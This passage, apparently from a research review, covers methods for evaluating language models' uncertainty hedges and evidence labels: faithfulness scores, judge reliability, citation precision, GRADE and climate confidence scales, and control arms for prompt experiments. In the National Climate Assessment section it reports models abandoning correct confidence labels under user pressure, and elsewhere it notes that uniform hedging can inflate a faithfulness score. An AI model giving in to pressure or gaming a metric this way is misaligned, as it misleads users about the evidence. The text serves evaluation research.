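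This gives 0.50 for $d = 1$, 0.66 for $d = 0.8$ and 0.75 for $d = 0.5$. A model that attached the same "maybe" to everything could therefore score 0.75, while models scored at most 0.70 in the original experiments and at most 0.72 with the simple prompts in *MetaFaith*. The original paper gives 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, but a level drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 would score 0.67.

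A disclosure prompt can improve cMFG by adding the same mild hedge to every answer, just as it can improve ECE by lowering every stated confidence. To detect this, a researcher should also report the correlation between decisiveness and consistency across answers, which would be zero if all the hedges were alike. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation in two of their best-scoring combinations of model, prompt and question set.

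The score can also go wrong when some bins are empty. With no uncertainty prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both have a cMFG of 0.00 on a set of hallucination-detection questions in *MetaFaith*. This is possible only if nearly every answer's confidence was close to 0 or 1, leaving the bins between them empty, so the 0.5 baseline doesn't apply to these scores. Both papers leave out answers that decline the question, because they contain no assertion to score.

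### Consistently wrong and perfectly faithful

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that always gives the same wrong age without hedging has an F of 1.

Yona and colleagues accept this and defend it in two ways. First, they argue that calibration is too demanding. A model can match its hedges to the truth only if it can distinguish its true claims from its false ones, and it is often worst at this where hedges matter most. A model without this ability would have to hedge every claim equally, which would make its hedges useless. Consistency, by contrast, is always achievable in principle. Second, they imagine a model that has learned a conspiracy theory from its training text and has high confidence in it. Hedging the theory heavily would misrepresent that confidence.

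The conspiracy example shows that faithfulness is a kind of honesty, but a reader deciding whether to believe the theory would still be better off with the unfaithful hedge. The argument about ability is stronger, but faithfulness helps readers only if consistent answers are more likely to be correct. How well consistency predicts correctness varies with the model. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, measured this on multiple-choice questions for Qwen3 models of different sizes, using ten extra answers per question. The AUROC of consistency rose from 0.63 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 0.82 for one with 32 billion.

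A high cMFG also does not imply that consistency is well calibrated. Liu and colleagues correlated cMFG across question sets with the Brier score of consistency, for which lower is better. The correlation was positive in all 16 models, from 0.04 to 0.66, so models tended to score as more faithful on question sets where their consistency was a worse guide to correctness. A test of a disclosure prompt therefore needs to measure accuracy and calibration as well as faithfulness.

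### How well the judge matches people

Judges are good at deciding whether two answers contradict each other. Yona and colleagues calculated confidence figures for 100 examples, first from their judge's decisions and then from their own labels, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.97. Rating decisiveness is harder, partly because people disagree about what hedges mean.

Liu and colleagues tested seven judge models with several sets of instructions, comparing the judges' scores with human ratings on short answers and longer passages. For the short answers, they added a hedge to each of 300 model answers and used survey ratings of the same hedges. The best combination of judge model and instructions had a Pearson correlation of 0.665 and a rank correlation of 0.643. For the longer passages, they used 800 texts that people had already rated for decisiveness, and the correlations were 0.680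 and 0.663.

The instructions from the original faithfulness paper did far worse on the short answers, with correlations of 0.210 and 0.063. Yona and colleagues had compared the judge's average score for each hedge with the survey and found general agreement. Averaging over many answers with the same hedge hides how much individual scores vary, which may be why the problem didn't show up.

A correlation of 0.665 means the human ratings account for about 44% of the variation in the judge's scores. The true figure may be slightly lower, because the researchers used the same texts to choose the best of many combinations and to measure its performance. But survey respondents rated hedges in isolation, so some of the mismatch in the first check may come from the rest of the answer affecting the judge's scores.

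Averaging over many questions removes some of this error. If the judge were typically off by 0.2 per answer in random directions, the error in average decisiveness over 1,000 answers would be about 0.006. Averaging helps F less because F uses the size of each gap between decisiveness and consistency and ignores its direction. If an answer's decisiveness and consistency are both 0.6, a judge that scores the wording at 0.5 or 0.7 lowers F by 0.1 either way. When the gap is large, such errors mostly cancel out. Random error therefore lowers F more for a faithful prompt than for an unfaithful one, which brings their scores closer together.

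Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because averaging doesn't remove them and different prompts produce different hedges. Suppose the judge scores the decisiveness of "I believe" 0.1 lower than people do, and one prompt produces that phrase in half of its answers. The average decisiveness score for that prompt will be 0.05 too low. Many of the prompts compared in *MetaFaith* differ by 0.03 or less in average cMFG, which is too little to rank them with a judge this imprecise. To interpret such small differences, a researcher needs to have people rate a sample of answers from each prompt and check that the judge's errors are similar across prompts.

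Some wordings have no obvious score. Tao and colleagues' instructions to their judge include worked examples about the episode in which a character in the television series *Criminal Minds* becomes a profiler. An answer that says "in either the first or second episode" of season 6 scores 0.5. One that opens with "I'm not really sure about this" and then names a single episode scores 0.6. The answer with two options scores lower, even though it contains no hedge and is more likely to be true.

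### Hedges, numbers and token probabilities in 80 models

A decisiveness score can also be treated as a confidence score and compared with correctness. Tao and colleagues did this for 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. In a single prompt, they asked each model for a short explanation, an answer letter, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedges wherever it was uncertain. They took three confidence scores from each response: the stated number, the average token probability of the response, and a judge's rating of the wording with the number removed.

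Averaged over all the models, the rating of the wording did best, beating the next-best method by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. But the advantage was much larger for weak models than for strong ones, as these five illustrate:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated number | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 18% | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.754 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26% | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |
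| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 85% | 0.776 | not available | 0.741 |

A model that answers 18% of the questions correctly is unlikely to be skilled at hedging. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so in those cases the score measured a failure to follow instructions.

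The judge may also have marked down explanations that it recognised as wrong, although it was told to consider only how certain the answer sounded. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the judge saw the question as well as the model's explanation, and the judge model answered about 79% of the questions correctly when tested. The researchers checked the judge on simple sentences such as "Laura believes it is highly likely that their boss owns a blue car", and it put the hedges in a sensible order. That check can't detect the problem, because the sentences have no right answer to recognise.

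Token probability was also at a disadvantage because the researchers averaged it over the whole response, which made it depend largely on how predictable the explanation was. They dropped an average of 17% of responses because they couldn't extract the answer or one of the confidence scores. The share dropped was highest for weak models.

All three scores come from the same responses to the same questions, so the comparison partly controls for question difficulty. But it doesn't adjust AUROC for difficulty, so a model could still score well merely by hedging more on hard subjects.

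### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Hedges could be informative even if a model uses them differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was highly consistent, a researcher could learn to read the word as a sign of high consistency. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether what a hedge indicates in one task carries over to another. They used 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets. For each hedge that a model used often enough, they averaged the consistency of the sentences containing it. They treated the absence of a hedge as a separate category.

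On new questions from the same set, these averages predicted a sentence's consistency with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Question difficulty seems to be one reason, since in seven of the models the correlation between a hedge's average consistency and the model's accuracy on the question set was above 0.6. So "probably" tends to go with more consistent answers on an easy set than on a hard one.

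The order of the hedges, from least to most consistent, appears more stable, but much of this stability comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The rank correlation between question sets was at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held steady for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether a sentence is hedged is more informative than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly". Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) likewise found models' command of such expressions limited and unstable when they tested it with controlled stories in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*.

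A more elaborate disclosure prompt doesn't necessarily help. Liu and Cohan told four models in a prompt that they had good access to their own uncertainty. In all four, the hedges then differed less in average consistency within a question set. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of these averages relative to their mean fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

The study measures the influence of difficulty but doesn't hold it fixed, so it can't show how much a hedge's meaning would shift between equally hard tasks. Either way, a researcher testing a disclosure prompt should convert hedges into numbers separately for each question set, based on how the model uses them there, or record only whether a hedge is present.

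### Inserting a hedge and training a model to use one

Of these studies, only *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) varies the stated certainty while keeping the question the same. The researchers took 7,731 facts, such as where a person died, and wrote one sentence for each candidate answer. The model's answer is the sentence it gives the highest probability, and its confidence is that sentence's share of the candidates' total probability. The researchers then added "possibly" or "certainly" to the sentences, as in "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan", and measured again.

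If models treated these words as people do, "possibly" would lower their confidence and "certainly" would raise it. "Possibly" reduced calibration error fairly consistently, though small models barely responded to expressions of doubt. The effect of "certainly" was less predictable, and it reduced overconfidence in two Gemma 3 models trained to follow instructions. Opening the sentence with "I'm 0% confident that" had a weaker and more variable effect than "possibly".

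The models were already overconfident, so anything that spread their probabilities more evenly would have improved calibration. The improvement therefore doesn't show that "possibly" helped separate the facts a model knew from its guesses. The models were also fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters. The researchers chose where the hedges went, whereas the usefulness of a disclosure prompt depends on where the model puts them.

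*It's All Training* (2026) describes models that learned to place uncertainty markers during training. The training text, called SYNTH, is artificial text generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and similar sources. Much of it includes written-out reasoning in which special symbols mark a step as certain or uncertain. To find out whether the symbols meant anything, the researchers asked the trained models what they knew about 500 of the Wikipedia topics. A judge model split each answer into single facts and checked them against the article. The researchers then compared answers whose reasoning contained more confident symbols with answers whose reasoning contained more uncertain ones:

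| Model size | Factual score, mostly confident symbols | Factual score, mostly uncertain symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion (1 billion active at a time) | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The three larger models' answers were less accurate and contained 15% to 20% fewer facts when their reasoning included uncertain symbols. The smallest model also gave fewer facts when its reasoning was uncertain (10.6 per topic, compared with 11.7), but those facts were no less accurate.

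The comparison doesn't control for topic difficulty. An obscure topic could produce both more uncertain symbols and more errors, so the symbols might mark hard topics without showing which claims about them are wrong. That would still help a reader decide which answers to check. A researcher could separate the two explanations by collecting several answers on the same topic and seeing whether those with more uncertain symbols contain more errors. The result also depends on training that most models haven't had, so it is weak evidence about what a disclosure prompt alone can achieve.

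## Checking labels of evidence quality

Unlike a hedge, an evidence label describes something outside the model, such as a web page or a body of research, so a researcher can compare it with the thing it describes. Suppose a model with a search tool writes "Daily walking lowers blood pressure in older adults [found online; source linked; strong evidence]." (The example is made up.)

The bracket contains three labels, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. If the linked page reports one small trial with exactly this result, the first two labels are accurate and the third is not. Each kind of label needs its own test:

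| What the label describes | Typical labels | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claim came from | Retrieved, recalled, inferred, guessed | Trace the claim to a record of what the model read |
| Whether a cited source supports it | A link or reference | Citation precision and recall |
| How strong the whole body of evidence is | High, moderate, low, very low | Weighted kappa or ranked probability score against expert labels |

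### Tracing a claim to its origin

People largely agree on what kind of source a sentence appeals to. In *FACTAPPEAL*, Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025) annotated 3,226 sentences from news articles, marking whether each factual claim had a source and what kind it was, such as a witness, an official, an expert or a research document. On a sample that both annotators labelled, their overall Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotations record only which source a sentence invokes, whether or not it is genuine. A test of a model's labels must also check whether the model used that source.

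If the model has a search tool, the software can log every page the model opens. To check the label "retrieved", a researcher looks for the page in the log and then for the claim on that page. To check "inferred", the researcher finds the premises and checks whether the conclusion follows from them.

Even when a claim matches the page, the model might have made the same claim without it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write encyclopedia articles without retrieval because it is hard to separate what a model remembered from what it copied once outside passages enter the prompt. Changing a detail on the page and asking again can help show whether the model used the page. If the changed detail appears in the new answer, the model took it from the page.

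When the model retrieves nothing, there is no retrieval log to check. Its answer depends on numerical weights adjusted during training on a huge amount of text, and those weights don't record which document contributed which fact. If a model labels a claim "recalled from a textbook", finding the claim in a textbook doesn't prove that the model learned it there, since many other pages may repeat it. Nor does a failed search prove that the model guessed, since the search may have missed the right page. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, point out that an invented medical claim may have no source in any collection for a search to find.

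A researcher can still test whether such labels are useful. Claims labelled "recalled" should recur more often than claims labelled "guessed" when the model answers the question again, and they should also be correct more often. Labels that pass both tests would help a reader decide what to check, even though nobody could confirm that the labels describe where the claims came from.

### Whether the cited source supports the claim

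A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because a real source doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate failures. Software can test whether a link works, but a person or a judge model has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim.

The usual scores for support are citation precision and citation recall:

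$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims their citations fully support}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims and cites one page for each of four. If three of those pages support their claims, precision is 75% and recall is 30%. A model can raise its precision by citing sources only for its safest claims. A disclosure prompt that requires a source for every claim may raise recall but add bad citations.

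Judges apply these definitions differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a recall score of 0 to a claim that needs a citation but lacks one, while its precision instructions accept a snippet that supports only some of the claim's key points. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, counts a claim as fully supported only if the quotations cover all of it. But if only a source's title is available, the judge may accept the source because the title sounds relevant. Two systems with the same reported citation precision may therefore differ a good deal in how well their sources support their claims.

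*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to compare each statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, cited or not. Its citation accuracy is the same as precision. Its citation thoroughness is the share of all supporting statement-source pairs that the answer cites. For example, an answer with seven citations, four of them accurate, and ten supporting pairs has an accuracy of 4/7 and a thoroughness of 4/10. Thoroughness is stricter than recall because it counts every supporting source. A claim with three supporting sources, only one of them cited, has full recall but a thoroughness of one third.

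They put 303 questions to nine public configurations of search and research tools in August 2025. Four of the results show how widely the systems differed:

| System | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
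| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

These figures are rough. The judge's verdicts on support correlated with human labels at only 0.62 in 100 checks. The software couldn't open about 15% of the pages, so a statement whose only source was one of those pages would count as unsupported. The Perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about 30 statements, with 0.2 citations per statement, so at 58% accuracy a typical answer had three or four accurate citations. But only about seven statements per answer were relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, roughly one answer in six would contain a supported one. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

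Other audits found much better support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* quotes citation accuracies from another evaluation that range from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports a 2026 audit that classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. The gap between 11% and 97.5% probably reflects differences in how a claim was defined, which pages were checked and how strict the judge was, as well as differences between systems. A published rate therefore can't serve as a baseline. The researcher has to audit baseline and prompted answers with the same procedure, and should run each question several times because the sources a system cites can change between runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that earlier work on citation quality omitted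 this variation.

A source that supports a claim may still be a poor source. The same survey describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as AI-generated, though detectors make mistakes. An answer can get a perfect citation score while citing another model's unchecked output.

### Keeping "not mentioned" apart from "contradicted"

A claim that a source doesn't support may contradict the source or merely be missing from it. Saeed and Razniewski's results show how much the estimated error rate depends on separating these cases. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and a judge model compared their claims with Wikipedia where it covered the subject. The judge found support for 68.4% of the claims, a contradiction for 1.2%, and too little information to decide for 30.5%. Counting every unsupported claim as false would give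 an error rate of nearly 32%, while leaving out the undecided claims would give one of about 2%. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the undecided claims may include both inventions and true facts that Wikipedia omits.

The number of undecided claims also depends on the search method. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check the same medical claims against passages found by four search methods. It returned "no evidence" for 26.0% of the claims with one method and 8.0% with another. They then compared its verdicts with errors that practising clinicians had marked and double-checked. When they counted only "refuted" as a sign of error, they caught 25.6% of the errors, and 56.4% of the flagged claims were wrong. When they also counted "no evidence" and "ambiguous", they caught 55.8% of the errors, but only 47.1% of the flagged claims were wrong.

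Expert labels aren't always consistent. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to classify claims as entailed by a scientific reference, contradicted by it, or unverifiable. The entry had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o. F1 combines precision and recall for each label, and a perfect score is 1. When the team inspected the data, they found that experts had sometimes labelled a missing detail as a contradiction and sometimes as unverifiable, with almost identical justifications.

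The competition's test set contained only claims on which an expert and a model had initially disagreed, so its results exaggerate the difficulty. A researcher should still write an explicit rule for missing details and have two people apply it to a sample before using a judge model for the rest.

### Two scales for a whole body of evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used scale in medicine. Reviewers use it to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect on a particular outcome, so a drug may have a high certainty rating for pain relief and a low one for survival.

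| GRADE level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but may differ substantially |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, evidence that fits the question only indirectly, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect or an effect that grows with the dose.

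Climate assessments combine the quality of the evidence with the amount of agreement among experts. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, summarise the scale of the US National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires:

| Confidence | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Strong: established theory, multiple sources, accepted methods | High consensus |
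| High | Moderate: several sources, some consistency | Medium consensus |
| Medium | Suggestive: few sources, limited consistency | Competing schools of thought |
| Low | Inconclusive: limited sources, inconsistent findings | Disagreement |

"High" is the top level in GRADE but the second-highest in the climate scale. If a prompt uses the labels "high, medium or low evidence" without defining them, the model's answers depend on which definitions it applies, and any comparison with expert labels partly measures the effect of those definitions.

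### Scoring distance from the experts' label

The levels have an order, so answering "high" when experts chose "very high" is a smaller error than answering "low". Plain accuracy counts both as simply wrong. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account. Number the levels from 1 to $K$ and write $O_{ij}$ for the share of claims that the experts put at level $i$ and the model at level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share that would fall there if the model used each label as often as it does now but without regard to the claim. With linear weights,

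$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}|i-j|\,E_{ij}}$$

If the model's labels differ from the experts' by 0.3 levels on average, and the difference expected by chance is 0.6 levels, kappa is 0.5. A model that gives every claim the same label scores 0, however common that label is among the experts.

The method only makes sense for ordered categories, so it can't score labels such as "retrieved" and "recalled". For some scales, it's unclear whether the categories are ordered. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* compared GPT-4o with human raters on questions about trial quality, using weights that put "no information" halfway between "yes" and "no", but a paper that leaves out a detail isn't necessarily of middling quality on that point.

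The ranked probability score (RPS) can also use the probabilities that the model gives to the different labels. For each cut-off on the scale, it compares the model's total probability up to that level with the correct total, which is 1 if the true label lies at or before the cut-off and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{RPS} = (P_1 - T_1)^2 + (P_2 - T_2)^2 + \dots + (P_{K-1} - T_{K-1})^2$$

Here $P_k$ is the model's total at cut-off $k$ and $T_k$ is the correct total. On the climate scale, numbered from "very high" to "low", there are three cut-offs. If the truth is "very high", the correct totals are 1, 1 and 1:

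| Model's answer | Totals at the three cut-offs | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly "very high" | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Half "very high", half "high" | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| A quarter on each level | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Certainly "high" | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Certainly "low" | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Some researchers divide the RPS by the number of cut-offs so that it runs from 0 to 1. When a model gives only a single label, its undivided RPS is the number of levels between its label and the experts' label, the same distance that linear weighted kappa uses.

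### The National Climate Assessment study

Koneru and colleagues tested whether models give the same confidence label as climate experts, and whether they stick to it when a user objects. They took 770 claims from the Fourth and Fifth National Climate Assessments. Experts had rated their confidence as very high for 172 of the claims, high for 415, medium for 170 and low for 13. The researchers tested 19 models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. Each model chose one of four letters, and the researchers calculated its answer from the letters' token probabilities.

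They varied how much of the report the model saw:

1. The claim alone.
2. The claim and a description of the evidence.
3. The same material, plus a description of research gaps.
4. All of this, plus the report's explanation of its confidence rating.

Each version came with either a neutral question or one of three kinds of pressure, giving 16 conditions. In the first, the user stated a contrary belief. In the second, the user doubted the rating and asked whether the model was sure. In the third, the user said that experts disagreed with it.

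With no pressure, more context usually improved the labels. When the models saw only the claim, Mistral-7B matched the experts on 52.9% of claims and Qwen2.5-7B on 50.5%, both below the 53.9% that always answering "high" would have scored. Always answering "high" would have an average RPS of 0.48. Giving each level a probability equal to its share of the dataset would score 0.37, so a model with an RPS above 0.37 does worse than a guess based only on how common the labels are.

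Under an appeal to authority, Mistral-7B's accuracy on bare claims fell from 52.9% to 4.3%. Additional context helped it recover, though it didn't help every model:

| Accuracy under an appeal to authority | Claim only | With evidence | With research gaps | With confidence explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
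| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Llama and Gemma did worse when they saw the evidence, and worse again when they saw the research gaps, possibly because an account of what scientists don't know gives a model reasons to agree with a sceptical user. The results in the last column are more troubling. The explanation of the rating uses the report's own confidence terms, so the model mostly needed to read the label, not judge the evidence. Even so, the best result under authority that Koneru and colleagues single out was only 66.5%, for Qwen2.5-32B.

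The damage depended on the kind of pressure. Llama-3.1-8B's score on bare claims fell from 31.8% to 28.3% under the appeal to authority, but to 14.7% when the user asked whether it was sure. Larger models didn't consistently resist pressure better. Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B both scored 0% on bare claims under authority, while the smaller Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% with and without pressure. That score is within two or three claims of what a model would get by answering "high" every time, so its stability may not reflect robustness.

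The paper is inconsistent about what the user said. Its description of the method says the user always pushed towards the far end of the scale, asking for "low" on a "high" claim and "very high" on a "medium" claim. But its examples include a milder push from "high" to "medium", and in the printed prompts the user always asks for "low". The scores of 0% fit the description of the method best, because a model that always gave in to a demand for "low" would have been right on the 13 claims that deserved that label.

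All 19 models are small by current standards, and they had to answer with a letter without reasoning first, so the percentages probably don't apply to the best chatbots. A researcher can still use the design to test whether evidence labels describe the evidence or follow the user's opinion, by asking for the labels once neutrally and once after the user has expressed an opinion.

### Models that grade medical evidence

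Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 openly available models to rate the evidence behind clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Without examples, six gave unusable answers. The rest had a median accuracy of 22.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and the median rank correlation between their grades and the reference grades was −0.03. Showing them eight graded examples barely improved the results.

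A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity reached 47.1% accuracy, and Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information about evidence strength that they don't express. Accuracy alone doesn't support this, because always answering "low" would have scored 48.5% on the same claims. The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the reference grades, which is better evidence. But much of that signal came from the wording of the claims, and the signal didn't transfer to other topics or grading systems.

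The test was also harder than it sounds because the reference grades weren't formal GRADE ratings. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's estimated risk of bias ranked among the others. A model that saw only a trial's finding, without its methods, often had no way to work out the grade. The result is a strong reason for caution about labels that models write from memory, but it is weaker evidence about models that can read the studies.

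Tests in which models read the underlying studies have had mixed results. Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the same studies that expert reviewers had used and found that all of them accepted low-quality findings too readily. Several groups have tested models on risk of bias, one of the things GRADE reviewers consider. Risk of bias is how likely a trial's design is to have distorted its result. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* reports agreement (kappa) of 0.27 to 0.39 between four models and human ratings with an older assessment tool, but only 0.06 to 0.13 with its replacement.

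Human reviewers may not agree with each other much better than models agree with them. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, the median weighted kappa was 0.33 between OpenAI's o3 and an expert panel, and 0.28 between that panel and a second group of human reviewers. A model's kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the kappa between two experts on the same claims.

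GPT-5 did better in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covered research on microbes and cancer. On multiple-choice questions, it was among the models that agreed most with the expert consensus. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the experts, and more than the experts agreed with one another. A panel of models is a poor substitute for expert labels because the models may share the same mistakes.

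The people who maintain GRADE are cautious about automating it. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated rating tool that the GRADE Working Group is developing. In January 2026, Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's founders, wrote for the EBHC Conference on evidence-based health care that models can't yet replace the judgement that rating requires. Among other things, a human reviewer has to specify the exact clinical question and the size of effect that would matter to patients.

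### Whether strong labels go with correct claims

Strength labels can be compared with experts' judgments, but a reader may care more about whether claims labelled "strong" are true more often than claims labelled "weak". Suppose a model gives each label to 100 claims, and 90 of the strong ones and 70 of the weak ones are correct, a difference of 20 percentage points. Treating the labels as a two-step confidence score gives an AUROC of 0.66, so they carry some information, but ten of the claims labelled strong are still false. As with any confidence score, the researcher should also check whether the result holds among claims of similar difficulty.

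The two tests can conflict, because good evidence sometimes turns out to be misleading. Tayebi Arasteh's dataset includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. Because he added these cases deliberately, 396 of the 513 claims with a "high" grade are false. A model that matched every grade would be wrong about most of the claims it labelled "high". That proportion doesn't measure how often doctors reverse well-supported practices, but it shows that the result can depend on which claims are chosen.

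When the evidence is weak, by contrast, nobody knows whether the claim is true. Of the 15,025 claims that Tayebi Arasteh graded low or very low, only 26 have a definite verdict. A researcher who tests only those 26 is using unusual claims that other evidence happened to settle. A fairer test would use claims that had only weak support when the model's training ended and that a large trial has since settled, so that the model couldn't have learned the outcome.

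## Setting up the comparison with baseline answers

A disclosure prompt usually changes several things at once. It makes the instructions longer, implies that somebody will check the answer, and may include requests for both stated uncertainty and evidence labels. If prompted answers score better than baseline answers, any of these changes could be the reason. A researcher can separate their effects by testing several versions of the prompt, called arms, on the same questions.

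### Five arms

Four arms cover every combination of the two instructions. The fifth uses a prompt as long as the combined one but asks only for care, for example by telling the model to read the question closely and think before answering. It must not mention doubts, sources or caveats, or it becomes a disclosure prompt itself. The accuracies here are made up:

| Arm | Asks for uncertainty | Asks for evidence labels | Accuracy |
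|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | 60% |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | 61% |
| Labels | No | Yes | 61% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 63% |
| Care only | No | No | 62% |

A researcher who ran only "both" and "baseline" would credit disclosure with three points. But asking for care gains two points without any disclosure, which leaves one. Each contrast answers a different question:

| Contrast | What it isolates | Result |
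|---|---|---|
| Average of (uncertainty − baseline) and (both − labels) | Asking for uncertainty | 1.5 points |
| Average of (labels − baseline) and (both − uncertainty) | Asking for labels | 1.5 points |
| (Both − labels) − (uncertainty − baseline) | Whether each instruction strengthens the other | 1 point |
| Care only − baseline | A longer prompt that asks for care | 2 points |
| Both − care only | Disclosure, with prompt length held equal | 1 point |

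The third contrast combines four noisy averages without halving the result, so its standard error is about twice that of the first two. Detecting an effect of the same size takes about four times as many questions.

*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) used a similar design to test long prompts that tell a model to work like a particular kind of scientist. The controls were a minimal prompt, a single sentence naming the profession, a general guide to scientific rigour, and a length-matched prompt for an unrelated profession. On 4,488 science questions, the full prompt changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by −0.6 percentage points compared with the minimal prompt (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2).

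The controls were useful on one question set, where the connection to the model often failed. The minimal prompt produced a correct answer at the first attempt on 54.0% of questions and the full prompt on 71.6%. Comparing only these two prompts might have suggested that professional knowledge caused the gain. However, the general guide and the wrong profession's prompt were about as reliable as the full prompt, so the gain came from the length or format of the prompt.

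Other experiments have run into the same problem. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model that read a long list of candidate solutions did worse than one that started from scratch, and much of the loss also appeared when the solutions were for unrelated problems. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes a redesigned memory system for AI agents that differed from the old one in three ways. In a factorial experiment, which tests changes in different combinations, adding information to the memory's index produced a gain of 0.198. The other two changes, both to the prompt, had estimated effects of 0.013 and −0.019, which were indistinguishable from zero.

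Asking a model to be careful may do little on its own. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could name who wrote academic papers, and a prompt that stressed care and attention to detail barely changed the rate of invented answers. That result covers only one wording and one task, so a test of disclosure still needs its own comparison arm in which the prompt asks only for care.

### Questions that leave room for change

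The questions need answers that a grader can check, and they should range from easy to hard. In Kassis's experiment, accuracy on a chemistry set was above 90% in every arm, which left little room for any prompt to help. Very hard questions also leave little room for improvement, because a model can't gain missing knowledge by checking itself.

Researchers should measure question difficulty in a separate trial run. If they picked questions that the baseline got wrong and compared those same answers with prompted ones, the prompt would appear to help even if it did nothing. Some of the errors would have happened by chance, and asking again would correct them.

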